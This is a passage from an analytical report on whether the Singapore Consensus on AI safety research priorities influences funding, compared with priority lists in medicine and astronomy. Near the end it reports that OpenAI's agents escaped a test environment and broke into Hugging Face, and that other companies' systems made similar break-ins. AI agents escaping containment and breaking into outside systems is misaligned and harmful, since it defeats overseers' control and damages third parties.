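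The Consensus has the opposite weakness. Many more people contributed to it, but their agreement gives little guidance on which topic should come first. It is hard to get both broad agreement and a ranking, because a ranking needs people to compare topics outside their own speciality, and a group of more than 100 will rarely agree on those comparisons. The contributors could have published their individual rankings next to the common text, as the survey did with its averages and variances, to show readers where they disagreed.

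### What a broad list can still do

A list that barely ranks its topics can still help define what counts as AI safety research. Suppose a science ministry sets aside money for "AI safety" without defining it. A company could apply with a project to make its model better at long tasks, arguing that a competent model makes fewer mistakes. Both editions limit their scope to research that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful", and the ministry could adopt that limit. Bengio and colleagues also warn against "safetywashing", the use of safety to justify work that brings no net safety benefit. The limit and the warning would help the ministry refuse such a project, but they wouldn't help much in choosing between two genuine safety projects.

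Policy research remains outside the boundary, but the boundary isn't perfectly sharp. The 2026 section on institutions for AI agents covers market rules, reputation systems and bodies that would give guidance on acceptable AI behaviour, so some of the 26 policy papers in the dataset might fit there.

Besides making joint tests easier, shared definitions can make countries' spending comparable. Song and colleagues give the example of an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. The filter belongs to one area if it counts as part of the AI system and another if it doesn't. If Japan counts it and Korea doesn't, their spending figures for each area can't be compared, and each country might wrongly conclude that the other neglects something. An agreed definition would prevent that mistake if both countries used it.

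The label "area of mutual interest" comes closest to a method of sorting topics. It separates them by how easily competitors can share the work, not by how important they are. Bucknall and colleagues, from whom the Consensus took the idea, say they did not try to investigate the specific benefits of cooperation in each area. Two rival institutes looking for a first joint project could reasonably start with the label, but it is less useful to a national funder working alone.

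Besides risk thresholds and incident records, the 2025 edition attaches the label to some research on dangerous capabilities and to the assessment of companies' risk-management frameworks. The 2026 edition keeps thresholds and incident reporting and adds at least four more:

- shared filters that remove material such as bioweapon protocols from training data
- risk management for open-weight models
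- hardware that can prove what someone is running on it, without exposing private information
- common standards for AI agents

The label's meaning has changed from things that developers would find it in their own interest to share, in 2025, to things on which they can collaborate with minimal risk, in 2026. Data filters fit both definitions, because they are easy to share and no developer gains from having bioweapon protocols in its training data. Bengio and colleagues justify including open-weight models by pointing out that these models cross borders and that no single developer can control them. That shows that countries share the problem, but not that they can work on it together with little risk.

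Both editions also say that they do not mark every example, so a topic without the label may still be safe to share. Institutes can use the label to find candidates for joint work, but not to rule topics out.

### Whether the scope is too narrow

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, makes the opposite complaint, arguing that AI safety defines catastrophe in a way that leaves out harm to Black people. Silva draws on Sylvia Wynter, who holds that the modern Western idea of the human takes the white, middle-class man to stand for everyone. On this view, when safety researchers count bioweapons and loss of control as safety problems but treat racial discrimination as a matter for "ethics", they are also deciding whose suffering counts as a catastrophe.

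Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none makes it a central subject. 11% of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

Part of this contrast follows from the definitions. Silva put research on discrimination under ethics and research on misuse, misalignment and catastrophic risk under safety, so a paper mainly about racial bias could hardly count as a safety paper. The classifier also read only titles and abstracts. But the definitions don't explain the whole contrast, because a safety paper on safeguards could still mention that they work less well for some racial groups, and almost none of the abstracts mention race.

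Silva criticises AI safety in general, but much of the criticism applies to the Consensus. Neither edition has a heading for discrimination or racial bias, but both comment briefly on related issues in sections on other subjects. The first lists inequality among the impacts that field tests could study. The second says that researchers should consider under-represented people, and that technical work on balancing different groups' values can distract from systematic bias and unequal power.

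The second edition does pay more attention to harms that people already suffer. Its priorities now include child sexual abuse material, nudification and the effects of chatbots on vulnerable users. Racial harm did not receive the same treatment, but it would fit within an existing area. Both editions call for agreed risk thresholds, and a threshold could, for example, require a developer to act if its system makes many more errors about Black patients than about white ones. Silva reports that most companies' safety frameworks have no trigger of this kind, although Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover discrimination.

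Topics differ in how much listing them could change. Naming interpretability adds little because hundreds of papers on it already exist, whereas naming racial harm as a safety problem would call for work that very few researchers now do. A defender of the Consensus could reply that fairness research already has its own conferences and that a longer list would guide funders even less. The point about length is fair, but it doesn't remove this difference between topics.

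The selectivity estimate can't settle this dispute, because it covers only 2,328 papers already classified as safety research, and papers on ethics and fairness were in a separate class. The Consensus can cover a broad range of what safety researchers count as their field and still look narrow to people who think the field should include ethics and fairness.

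## Studies of priority lists and targeted money in other sciences

The Singapore Consensus is less than two years old, and AI safety has no comparison group of researchers who never heard of it. Medicine and astronomy offer better evidence. Studies in these fields have compared scientists who won targeted funding with others who were turned down or never applied, and some of the fields' priority lists are old enough to check against what happened next.

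### The price of a small change of direction

The most detailed study is Myers's "The Elasticity of Science" (2020), which examines the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH fund projects that scientists propose themselves, but also issue calls for research on topics that the NIH choose. For each call that Myers studied, the NIH set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Myers's data have about 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call, and the scientist applied in only about 5 or 6 of every 10,000 pairs.

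To put a price on changing direction, Myers had to measure how far each call was from a scientist's past work. He used an algorithm that compares the topics in two documents, here the text of the call and the scientist's publications:

*weight of a topic in a document = λ × √(1/f)*

*similarity of two documents = the sum, over all topics, of weight in the first × weight in the second*

Here λ rises with how often the topic comes up in the document, and f is how common the topic is in the whole literature. Sharing a rare topic therefore raises the similarity much more than sharing a common one. Suppose a call and a scientist's paper share two topics, each with a λ of 1. If one document in four is about vaccines, that topic has a weight of √4 = 2 and adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the similarity. If one in a hundred is about the Zika virus, that topic has a weight of √100 = 10 and adds 10 × 10 = 100.

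Myers then looked at which calls scientists applied to. The more often they applied to calls far from their past work when the sum on offer was large, the easier he could infer it was for them to change direction. He also adjusted for the number of rivals a scientist could expect, because a large sum attracts more of them. In one version of the analysis in Myers's appendix, one standard deviation more money raised the chance of an application by about 4 in 10,000, while one standard deviation more similarity to the scientist's past work raised it by about 17 in 10,000. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

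In the 2018 working paper, Myers estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year, which implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year. One standard deviation is not far. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine, and an average one would be a trial of a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, both also in rhesus monkeys. Getting the team to do the average project instead of the very similar one would take the fourfold increase.

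In a later summary, Myers estimated that it takes about $4 million to get a scientist to change their work by 30%, roughly twice the average award in his data. These are *expected* sums, so a one-in-four chance of a $2 million grant counts as $500,000.

Myers inferred these prices from scientists' decisions to apply, without observing anyone accept $4 million to change topic. Scientists may avoid a call for reasons other than its distance from their own work. NIH staff told him that they use calls to fill gaps where they have no active grants, and some of those gaps may exist because researchers find the subject unpromising. In that case, the estimated price would include some of that reluctance as well as the cost of switching, and would be too high. Calls that come from Congress could make the estimate too low, since lobbying for a disease tends to coincide with good scientific opportunities.

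In one of Myers's samples, new investigators also submitted a smaller share of the applications to targeted calls (about 20%) than to open competitions (26%).

Myers is more favourable to targeting when he considers productivity. He concludes in the published article that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. This is a little stronger than his 2018 conclusion that the costs and benefits of targeted and untargeted research looked quite similar. The advantage seems to come from who applies, since Myers found a similar effect for both kinds of grant. Using one of his fullest sets of controls, he estimated that winning either kind raised the average impact factor of the journals scientists published in by about 7%.

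### Whether the change lasts

Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose odds of winning funding differed because of NIH budgeting. Those who won published more than those who didn't, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, found much the same in British data. They used statistical matching to compare 10,475 grant holders in physics, engineering and bioscience. Some had thematic grants, whose aims the funder proposed, and the others had grants for their own ideas. The study tracked their topics before, during and after the grant. Holders of thematic grants made larger changes of topic, but both groups tended to drift back to their earlier topics when the money ran out. The main weakness is that matching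 can balance only recorded characteristics, and researchers who already wanted to change topic might have sought thematic grants for that reason.

*Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, by Mancuso and Broström, examines targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, comparing winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who never applied. The study found that applicants moved towards the topic of the call more than non-applicants did, but there was no significant difference between winners and rejected applicants.

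Applying may itself change what people work on, because writing a proposal takes months of reading and talking to new collaborators. If so, the call produced additional research even from the losers. But the applicants may already have been moving towards the topic, in which case the call may have produced very little additional research. The Swedish result also conflicts with Myers's finding that winners moved closer to the call than losers, though there could be a smaller difference in Sweden that wasn't statistically significant.

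*Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, a study of grant holders in Norway and Switzerland by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), is the most discouraging of these studies for funders. It found no clear evidence that targeted grants lead to larger or more abrupt changes of topic than open ones. Topics changed gradually under both. RoRI looked only at publications, so the analysis would miss a programme that mainly produced patents or contacts with hospitals, and it grouped together programmes with very different designs.

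Together, these studies suggest that targeted money modestly changes what researchers work on for a few years, and in some countries not measurably more than open money does. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), a study of biomedical publications, suggests that shifts away from familiar areas could also lead to less impactful research. It supports Gläser's earlier conclusion that the most effective way to promote a topic is to give resources to people already working on it. That advice fits a funder who wants more papers on interpretability, but it is less useful for a topic such as harm to under-represented groups, which few safety researchers work on.

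### New descriptions for old work

If researchers relabel their work to win grants, their project descriptions should follow a funder's priorities more closely than their papers do. *How can we measure the evolution of health research?* compares the two, using text analysis and a trained classifier to sort descriptions of health projects and the resulting publications. It also compares the EU's framework programmes, which set strategic priorities, with the European Research Council's life-science grants and two types of NIH grant.

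Project descriptions under the EU programmes shifted strongly towards population health, diagnostics and health systems. Other funders' project descriptions were more stable and stayed mostly on basic biomedical research. Publications changed less than project descriptions did, and basic biomedical research remained central to them even in the EU programmes. The authors call this "partial translation of funding priorities into outputs".

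Some of the gap is probably relabelling. A cell biologist might describe a project as a step towards better diagnostics and then publish on cell biology. But the same gap would appear if an honest project on health systems led to a report for a ministry instead of a journal article, or if a project's main papers were still to come. Text analysis can't distinguish these cases because it measures only what people wrote. RoRI found a related gap between papers that acknowledged a targeted grant, which had a more distinctive topical focus, and the same researchers' wider output, which shifted less.

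Grant titles and abstracts are therefore likely to overstate any change the Singapore Consensus makes to research. Finding out whether a funding call on tamper resistance had changed what its winners work on would require reading all their papers, including those that don't mention the grant.

### The World Health Organization's priority diseases

The World Health Organization (WHO) keeps a list of diseases that it considers research priorities because they could cause a serious epidemic. The 2020 version had nine entries, including Ebola and Marburg virus disease, Lassa fever, Nipah, Rift Valley fever, Zika, and "Disease X", a placeholder for a pathogen not yet known to cause human disease. Like the Consensus, the list comes from international experts and has no research budget of its own.

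The obvious test is whether research grew faster on listed diseases than on comparable unlisted ones. If papers per year rose from 50 to 80 for a listed disease and from 50 to 75 for a similar unlisted one, listing could account for about 5 of the 30 extra papers, provided neither disease had an outbreak in the meantime.

Outbreaks make it difficult to measure the effect of the WHO's list of priority pathogens. *Consequences of Pathogen Lists* explains that the WHO's research blueprint, the programme behind the list, grew out of the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, when scientists struggled to do research under pressure. The epidemic also led to a wave of Ebola papers, so simply comparing the number of papers before and after the list would credit the list with work that the epidemic caused. The same problem affects priority lists for other dangerous pathogens. *Research prioritisation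 in preparedness for and response to outbreaks of high-consequence pathogens*, a review of priority-setting from 1975 to 2022, shows that such exercises increased after major outbreaks and focused mainly on the pathogens behind the largest epidemics.

Publication counts partly address this problem because some listed diseases have had no large epidemic. *Monitoring Symptoms of Infectious Diseases* counts papers in the PubMed database from 2000 to 2020. Interest in Ebola rose during the West African epidemic, which caused nearly 28,600 cases. Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, Nipah, Lassa and Marburg had few papers despite being on the list. About 70% of the papers that mention MERS, a listed coronavirus disease, appeared in 2020, after COVID-19 had increased interest in coronaviruses generally.

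This suggests that outbreaks matter much more than listing, but it doesn't show that listing had no effect. The number of papers on a disease could have doubled after it was listed and still be small, and these are totals, with no unlisted diseases for comparison. Many of the papers that mention MERS are probably about COVID-19.

Funding data can't yet settle the question either. *Living mapping review of global research funding for high-risk pathogens* describes a tracker of grants for all the listed diseases, but its baseline analysis includes only awards that started in 2020 or later. So it can show which listed diseases get more money than others, but not what they received before the WHO listed them.

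Only eight of the publications in the scoping review (6%) included a plan to review progress on their priorities, and seven of those belonged to one series on COVID-19.

### Questions that patients and clinicians rank

The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative, helps patients, carers and clinicians agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition. *Reflections on the James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership* (Drury, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages. A first survey collects questions, a second narrows them down, and participants settle the final order at a workshop. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a state funder, pays for the Alliance, but a place in the top ten doesn't come with a grant.

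These partnerships are a promising source of evidence because there are so many of them. *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* reports more than 150 and analyses 515 priorities from 51 of them, all set between 2016 and 2020. The analysis looks for themes common to several partnerships. It does not measure what share of the priorities researchers later studied, which is what a funder would most like to know.

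For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (2020), Staley, Crowe and colleagues interviewed 20 people who knew about 25 partnerships, including 13 who had led one, three patients, three researchers and one funder. They note that few studies had examined how partnerships plan for what happens after the ranking. Such interviews can explain why some questions were funded and others weren't, but they can't reliably estimate the share of questions that get funded, because the interviewers chose the sample for variety and people who led a partnership may remember its successes best.

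The closest thing to a completion rate comes from a list that doctors wrote for themselves. In 2015 PERUKI, a research network for children's emergency medicine in Britain and Ireland, published priorities developed from 60 questions from its members. About ten years later, *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that studies across several hospitals had addressed most of the initial priorities. However, the network wrote the list, ran studies on it and judged the result. The paper notes that the professionals involved may have had their own research agendas. They might have done many of the same studies without a list.

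A share would also mean little without a comparison. The Alliance's partnerships provide one because they narrow down a longer list, leaving questions that only just missed the top ten. The ranking probably made little difference if researchers took up four of the top ten and three of the next ten within five years, but it probably mattered if they took up eight and two. This test isn't possible for the Consensus, because neither edition publishes a list of topics that narrowly missed inclusion.

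### The projects that astronomers rank

About once every ten years, American astronomers agree on which telescopes, missions and programmes they want most. The National Academies' *The Space Science Decadal Surveys* (2015) describes these surveys as the community's consensus on priorities, addressed mainly to NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Both agencies can fund what the surveys recommend. The survey for the 1990s kept only about one in ten highly promising proposals.

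The surveys also get a public review halfway through the decade. The National Academies' *New Worlds, New Horizons* (2016) reviews what became of the 2010 astronomy survey. That survey was based on the NSF's astronomy budget roughly doubling over the decade, a more optimistic projection than the agencies' own guidance. Both agencies' actual budgets were considerably lower than projected.

Even high-ranked projects fell short of the survey's recommendations. The survey had given second place among large projects to both an expansion of NASA's Explorers, a series of small and medium-sized missions, and a new NSF programme for mid-scale projects on the ground. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that NASA had carried out fewer Explorers than recommended and that mid-scale funding had moved in the opposite direction from what the survey recommended. The reviewers also worried that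 the rising cost of WFIRST, a large space telescope, could crowd out smaller missions.

The Earth scientists' survey recommended 15 missions in 2007. About ten years later, when the next survey came out, SpaceNews reported that only one of them was in orbit and that NASA planned to launch a second within months. But the 2007 survey also led NASA to create a new category of low-cost missions chosen by competition.

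It is hard to say how much of this the surveys caused, because we can't observe what NASA would have done without them. It would presumably have built some of the same telescopes anyway. Counting launches also makes slow projects look like failures, since a mission can be under way for years before it flies. Still, the surveys provide a clear record of what the scientists asked for, in what order, and what they got.

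According to the National Academies, the surveys rank projects that have not started, while the agencies themselves decide whether to close existing facilities. Even the strictest of these lists is therefore more useful for deciding what to add than what to stop.

### Ranking, money and someone who must respond

These cases differ in whether the list ranks its entries, whether money comes with it, and whether anyone has to respond to it. Each difference should affect how much a list can change what researchers work on.

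| | Ranking | Money | Someone who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH targeted calls | One narrow topic per call | Yes, about $2–3 million per call | Yes, the NIH run the competition |
| WHO priority diseases | Selects diseases | None attached | No |
| James Lind Alliance | Yes, a top ten | Pays for the ranking, not for the studies | No |
| Decadal surveys | Yes, by size of project | Held by the agencies they address | In part: agencies can depart from the ranking, but a review checks progress |
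| Singapore Consensus, 2026 edition | Three critical priorities in no order | None attached | No |

The Consensus is most like the WHO's list. Both list research subjects but provide no money for them, and funders that ignore those subjects don't have to explain why. The 2026 edition of the Consensus sets three broad priorities, which makes it only slightly more like a ranking.

The table's four cases are too few to show how much each feature contributes, and the features tend to occur together, since an agency with a budget has good reason to ask for a ranking. The decadal surveys have most of the features the Consensus lacks, yet shortfalls in the agencies' budgets still undid parts of their plans. PERUKI's doctors apparently got through most of their list without needing an outside agency to respond, because the people who wrote the questions could also do the studies. Many contributors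 to the Consensus could do the same, but as with PERUKI, it would be unclear whether they would have done those studies anyway.

### How far this applies to AI safety

The NIH prices don't translate directly into a price for moving an AI safety researcher. Myers attributes switching costs partly to equipment, since a single biomedical laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000, and partly to specialised knowledge and personal preference. An interpretability researcher who moves to tamper resistance can often keep the same models and much of the same code, so her switching costs may be lower unless the new topic needs far more computing power.

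A bigger difference is that some AI safety research happens in companies. The grant studies all cover scientists who apply for money and publish their results, whereas an AI company can move a team to a new topic without a grant. A $3 million funding call would hardly affect its plans, though a sudden worry about a product might, and the company might not publish the resulting work. The NIH results are therefore a better guide to what universities and non-profits will do than to what Anthropic or OpenAI will do.

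AI safety topics can also change before a grant ends. The section on model organisms disappeared from the Consensus after 14 months, so a researcher who won a three-year grant for that topic in the summer of 2025 would spend most of it on a topic that no longer has its own section. Fast change can also help funders, because a temporary change of topic may be enough if a method for testing today's models is useful for only two years. Biomedical funders have more reason to be disappointed when scientists return to their old topics after four or five years, because the disease will still be there.

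In AI safety, as with disease, it is hard to separate the effect of a priority list from the effect of events. A model with new hacking abilities, such as Claude Mythos Preview, can draw funding to a listed topic, much as Ebola outbreaks did for a disease on the WHO's list. Priority topics with no recent incident would make the best test, just as Nipah and Lassa are more informative than Ebola. In the 2025 edition, the section on the science of measurement is a good candidate, because it is hard to imagine an emergency that would have made funders rush to support it.

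## Citations and money in government and funder documents

The Singapore Consensus comes with no funding, so the research it lists depends on money from governments, companies and foundations. Many of these funders publish strategies, budgets and grant calls, which are the obvious place to look for the Consensus's influence.

A citation of the Consensus can be a *mention*, a *justification* or an *allocation*. In a mention, a minister lists the Consensus as something her country has done for AI safety. In a justification, she gives it as a reason for a decision. In an allocation, her ministry sets money aside for topics from the list and says so. Only an allocation identifies a sum and a topic, and even then the ministry might have spent the money on that topic without the Consensus.

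A funding allocation is most likely to appear in Singapore, because its government organised both exchanges and its officials helped to produce the text. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list IMDA staff as one steering committee member, two of the seven writing coordinators and four of the seven secretariat members. A Singaporean official who wanted to base a grant call on the Consensus would therefore have government colleagues who had worked on it.

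### How Singapore's officials cite it

*Strengthening global AI Safety*, which IMDA officials wrote for the OECD's website, recommends the Consensus to other governments as a "globally aligned research roadmap". The officials also hope the Consensus will encourage universities to take up advanced safety research, but they don't tie a grant or programme to that hope.

They do connect the Consensus to one of the OECD's own projects, the AI Capability Indicators, which compare AI systems with human abilities. They think the indicators directly support the Consensus's goals for risk assessment. That may well be true, but they give no sign that the OECD developed the indicators because of the Consensus, so this looks like a mild case of relabelling.

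Other citations are even more cursory. At a panel of digital ministers in February 2026, the moderator cited the Consensus as an example of Singapore's leadership in AI governance (transcript in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, 2026). The question that followed was about turning science into practical tools, not about research budgets.

The most important document of this kind is the update of Singapore's national AI strategy, published on 20 May 2026, the day after the second exchange ended. The Singapore government discusses the Consensus in the chapter on its role abroad and writes that its contribution to the safety research agenda has been "cited internationally", but doesn't name any document that cites it. The chapters on research and on trust in AI, which cover spending on safety research, don't mention the Consensus.

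That absence is more informative than most because the strategy has many cross-references. The trust chapter promises investment in AI safety and security research and refers readers to the research chapter for details. Neither chapter refers readers to the Consensus, although it lists priorities for that kind of research and appears a few pages later.

The Consensus appears in a chapter whose stated priority is to strengthen Singapore's position as a trusted hub where countries can talk and work together. This placement makes sense if the government values the Consensus mainly for diplomacy.

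### The billion-dollar research plan

The closest thing to a justification is in a speech by Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development. On 24 January 2026 she announced more than 1 billion Singapore dollars (S$) for public AI research between 2025 and 2030. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week* (2026), she recalls a recent conversation with Bengio about responsible AI and reminds the audience of the Consensus. A few minutes later she introduces the research plan with "against such a backdrop".

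But the backdrop also included Google DeepMind's new office in Singapore, a venture by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and a quantum-computing company that hoped to use Singapore's expertise in making chips. The speech gives no better grounds for thinking the Consensus was the reason for the AI budget than for thinking the quantum company was.

The reasons Teo does give are mostly specific to Singapore. She explains at length why the country should study AI that uses fewer resources. It already has one of the region's densest concentrations of data centres, is allowing for up to 50% more capacity, and has promised net-zero emissions by 2050. She compares this research with the decades of work that enabled Singapore to reclaim its wastewater. She mentions responsible AI only briefly, as another fundamental challenge. She also says the government was still "assessing the need" for a second exchange,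 which suggests the exchange was not yet a fixed part of its research planning.

MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) lists four priorities for fundamental research: responsible AI, resource-efficient AI, emerging methods and general-purpose AI. Its main text doesn't mention the Consensus. Only responsible AI is clearly close to the Consensus's subject. Responsible AI research involves designing systems that guard against malicious uses, such as producing harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years*.

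Spending rose sharply, which could be evidence that the Consensus had an influence. The Straits Times puts the previous round at more than S$500 million for 2019 to 2023, or about S$100 million a year, compared with about S$200 million a year under the new plan. The timing is also consistent with influence, since the new plan came nine months after the first exchange.

Earlier government plans explain the increase better than the Consensus does. Singapore's national strategy of December 2023, published about 16 months before the first exchange, had already committed the government to updating its AI research plans. Part of the S$1 billion also comes from the general research budget for 2021 to 2025, which the government drew up well before the Consensus. The Consensus might still have strengthened the case for including responsible AI, but the ministry hasn't published how much of the money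 will go to that priority, so nobody can put a figure on the effect.

The Singapore government's *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2030 Plan*, which sets out S$37 billion of spending on all sciences from 2026 to 2030, doesn't name the Consensus in its chapters on AI. Those chapters provide for research centres on responsible AI, a programme on AI security, and a Digital Trust Centre where researchers can develop and test technology for trustworthy AI. The plan's writers could have cited either edition of the Consensus, since BritCham Singapore's *New $300m grant to fund nascent technologies in Singapore under RIE2030* dates the plan's full release to 31 August.

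The security programme treats AI "as a target, tool and threat", so it overlaps with the 2026 edition's priority on AI-enabled cyberattacks. However, the Singapore government presents it as part of a cybersecurity programme that will also protect water, energy and shipping systems. Singapore runs one of the world's busiest ports, so it would have enough reason to fund such research even if AI scientists had not listed it as a priority.

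### Grant calls before and after the Consensus

The dates of Singapore's grant calls can easily mislead. The *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025), from the national programme AI Singapore, offers up to S$1.2 million per project, of which technical researchers can receive S$900,000 and social scientists and humanities scholars S$300,000. One of its four themes is the control of AI agents, including their "alignment and safety". Applications opened on 22 May 2025, two weeks after the first edition came out, and projects were due to start on 1 January 2026.

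The call was probably not a direct result of the Consensus, although those dates and topics might suggest it. AI Singapore announced the call and its themes on 15 April 2025, eleven days before the scientists met. The organisers had sent participants a draft of the Consensus before the meeting, so it could have influenced the call, but only very quickly. The other three themes (discrimination, copyright and social resilience) have no obvious source in the Consensus's list, which has no heading for discrimination and leaves out policy research.

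Singapore was also paying for safety research before 2025. In the summer of 2024, IMDA's *Digital Trust Centre (DTC Singapore) Innovation Grant Call* (2024) offered up to S$1 million for one-year projects on trust technology, a term that includes AI safety. Each research team needed a company partner and a real problem in which trust was a major concern.

| Document | Date | Sum | Topics related to safety | Is the Consensus cited? | What it builds on |
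|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Trust Centre call | Open June to August 2024 | Up to S$1 million per project | Trust technology, including AI safety | No, it came earlier | The centre's own objectives |
| AI Research-Governance call | Announced 15 April 2025 | Up to S$1.2 million per project | Control of agents; discrimination; social resilience | No, it came earlier | No source given for the themes |
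| National AI research plan | 24 January 2026 | More than S$1 billion, 2025–2030 | Responsible AI | Not found in the main text of the announcement | The national AI strategy and earlier research plans |
| Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2030 Plan | Full text 31 August 2026 | S$37 billion for all sciences, 2026–2030 | Responsible AI; AI security; trustworthy AI | Not found in the AI chapters | Earlier five-year plans and the updated AI strategy |

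The wording of AI Singapore's calls has changed little. Its *AI Governance Research Grant Call* (2023) sought research that would reduce the risks of AI by promoting "fairness, accountability, transparency, ethics, safety, and privacy". In February 2026, its *AISG PhD Fellowship Programme Application Guidelines* (2026) invited doctoral students to work on accountability, on transparent or explainable systems, and on "safe, fair and robust" AI. If the programme had taken its topics from the Consensus, published between the two, the list might have included more distinctive ones, such as the science of measuring AI systems or safeguards that survive retraining.

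The Consensus may still have influenced Singapore's grants. "Responsible AI" is a broad label, and the new research centres choose their specific topics later, once they are hiring staff. People who know the Consensus well may take part in those decisions. Bengio and colleagues list Leslie Teo of AI Singapore among the contributors for 2026, and Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University was on the steering committee. Either could recommend a topic from the Consensus without leaving a public record.

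Applicants to the 2025 call could also have drawn on the Consensus, even though the call did not cite it. They had two months to write their proposals, all after the first edition came out. Suppose a computer scientist had planned to propose a general study of agent reliability, read the Consensus in June and instead proposed a study of how to oversee agents more capable than their supervisors. The Consensus would then have changed her research, even though AI Singapore had announced the money before the Consensus existed. Finding such a case would require her early drafts or an interview with her, because the grant call would not show it.

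### The proposal to share reports of AI incidents

The most prominent citation so far came on 28 October 2026, when Prime Minister Lawrence Wong spoke at an online meeting of leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission. He proposed a voluntary pilot in which countries would report AI incidents to one another. According to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, the countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. They would learn from the pilot before considering anything larger.

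Wong argued that most knowledge about the safety of the newest models comes from their developers, but that governments and businesses also see serious failures when they use the models. Some of these failures are near misses, which cause no harm and so may not have to be reported. Airlines and regulators study near misses as well as crashes, and he wanted countries to do the same for AI.

He named the Consensus when he said that new efforts should build on existing ones. CNA reports that he also named a United Nations scientific panel on AI. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* paraphrases him as calling the Consensus a useful foundation, which goes a little further than a mention. But neither article reports him saying that he proposed the pilot because of the Consensus. His reasons were the recent failures and the example of aviation.

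The proposal still does better on the four checks than anything in Singapore's budget. It came after both editions, and Wong cited the Consensus in the same speech. Its content also matches the Consensus fairly well. The 2026 edition's note for policymakers includes "shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents" among its priorities, and both editions treat incident reporting as an area of mutual interest. The first edition used aviation as the precedent for such reporting.

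The match isn't exact, since Wong's pilot would cover more than cyber incidents, and it isn't unique to the Consensus. Wong's first step is close to the common definition of an AI incident that Bucknall and colleagues had already proposed. Aviation is also a natural comparison, so a speechwriter could have thought of it independently.

The bigger difficulty is that recent events gave urgent reasons to propose the pilot in October 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google then reported break-ins by their own systems, according to The Straits Times. On 21 September, Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries issued a joint declaration calling for control and international oversight of the most advanced models. In it, they referred to these cases and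 urged governments to develop shared ways of reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

By then Singapore had the idea from two sources, and its ministers were already using it. At a forum on Singapore's ties with China on 24 September, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, called for agreement on incident reporting. He, too, spoke amid alarm about the break-ins (The Straits Times, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). The October meeting followed up on the September declaration, so Wong was answering a request his own government had just signed.

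In May 2025, the first edition of the Consensus recommended shared records of serious incidents. Singapore proposed this pilot more than 17 months later, but only about three months after OpenAI's disclosure. The leaders' meeting that Wong addressed would probably not have happened if OpenAI's agents had stayed in their test environment. The Consensus supplied one example for his speech, and he could have made much the same speech without it.

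The Consensus may still have had a smaller effect. Hosting two meetings on the subject may have helped Singapore's officials have a modest proposal ready while other governments were still looking for one. That would count as additionality. Drafts of the speech, or an IMDA paper from before July 2026 on incident reporting, could show whether this happened.

The pilot is also not a research project. Wong did not promise money for it, and the news reports name no country that has agreed to take part. It would help research indirectly, by giving researchers shared records of failures that companies now keep to themselves. Bengio and colleagues hope that the Consensus can show where more reporting is "needed to enable research". The case that the Consensus influences research would be much stronger if participating countries used its definitions to sort their incidents or let outside scientists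 read the records.

The declaration is a useful test of the Consensus's reach because so many governments adopted it. The Straits Times lists several recent initiatives in connection with the declaration, including a draft code of conduct from Microsoft and safety proposals from OpenAI, but not the Consensus. Although a news report can leave things out, a document meant to show that the world's experts agree would have been an obvious one to cite in a call for international cooperation.

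### Funders outside Singapore

Several large funders decided to pay for safety research before the first exchange, so the Consensus could not have directly affected that decision or the original design of their funds. The Frontier Model Forum announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023, and Canada gave its new safety institute 50 million Canadian dollars in November 2024. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, opened a call worth about 40 million US dollars for technical safety research in February 2025. Its deadline was 15 April, the day that AI Singapore announced its own call and eleven days before the first exchange. Later grants from these funders could still reflect the Consensus.

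The British case is harder to interpret because influence may run in both directions. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund* lists the four priorities of the institute's Challenge Fund: safeguards against misuse, methods for controlling AI, alignment with human intentions, and the resilience of systems and infrastructure. The first edition draws on these priorities. Then, in July 2025, the institute opened the Alignment Project, an international fund that began with about £15 million for research on alignment and control.

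The Alignment Project came about twelve weeks after the Consensus. Its topics match the Consensus and two of the institute's earlier priorities equally well, so even a citation in the call would be weak evidence that the Consensus influenced the institute's choice of topics. A topic that appears in the Consensus and the new call but not in the institute's earlier plans would be better evidence.

### A list with money attached

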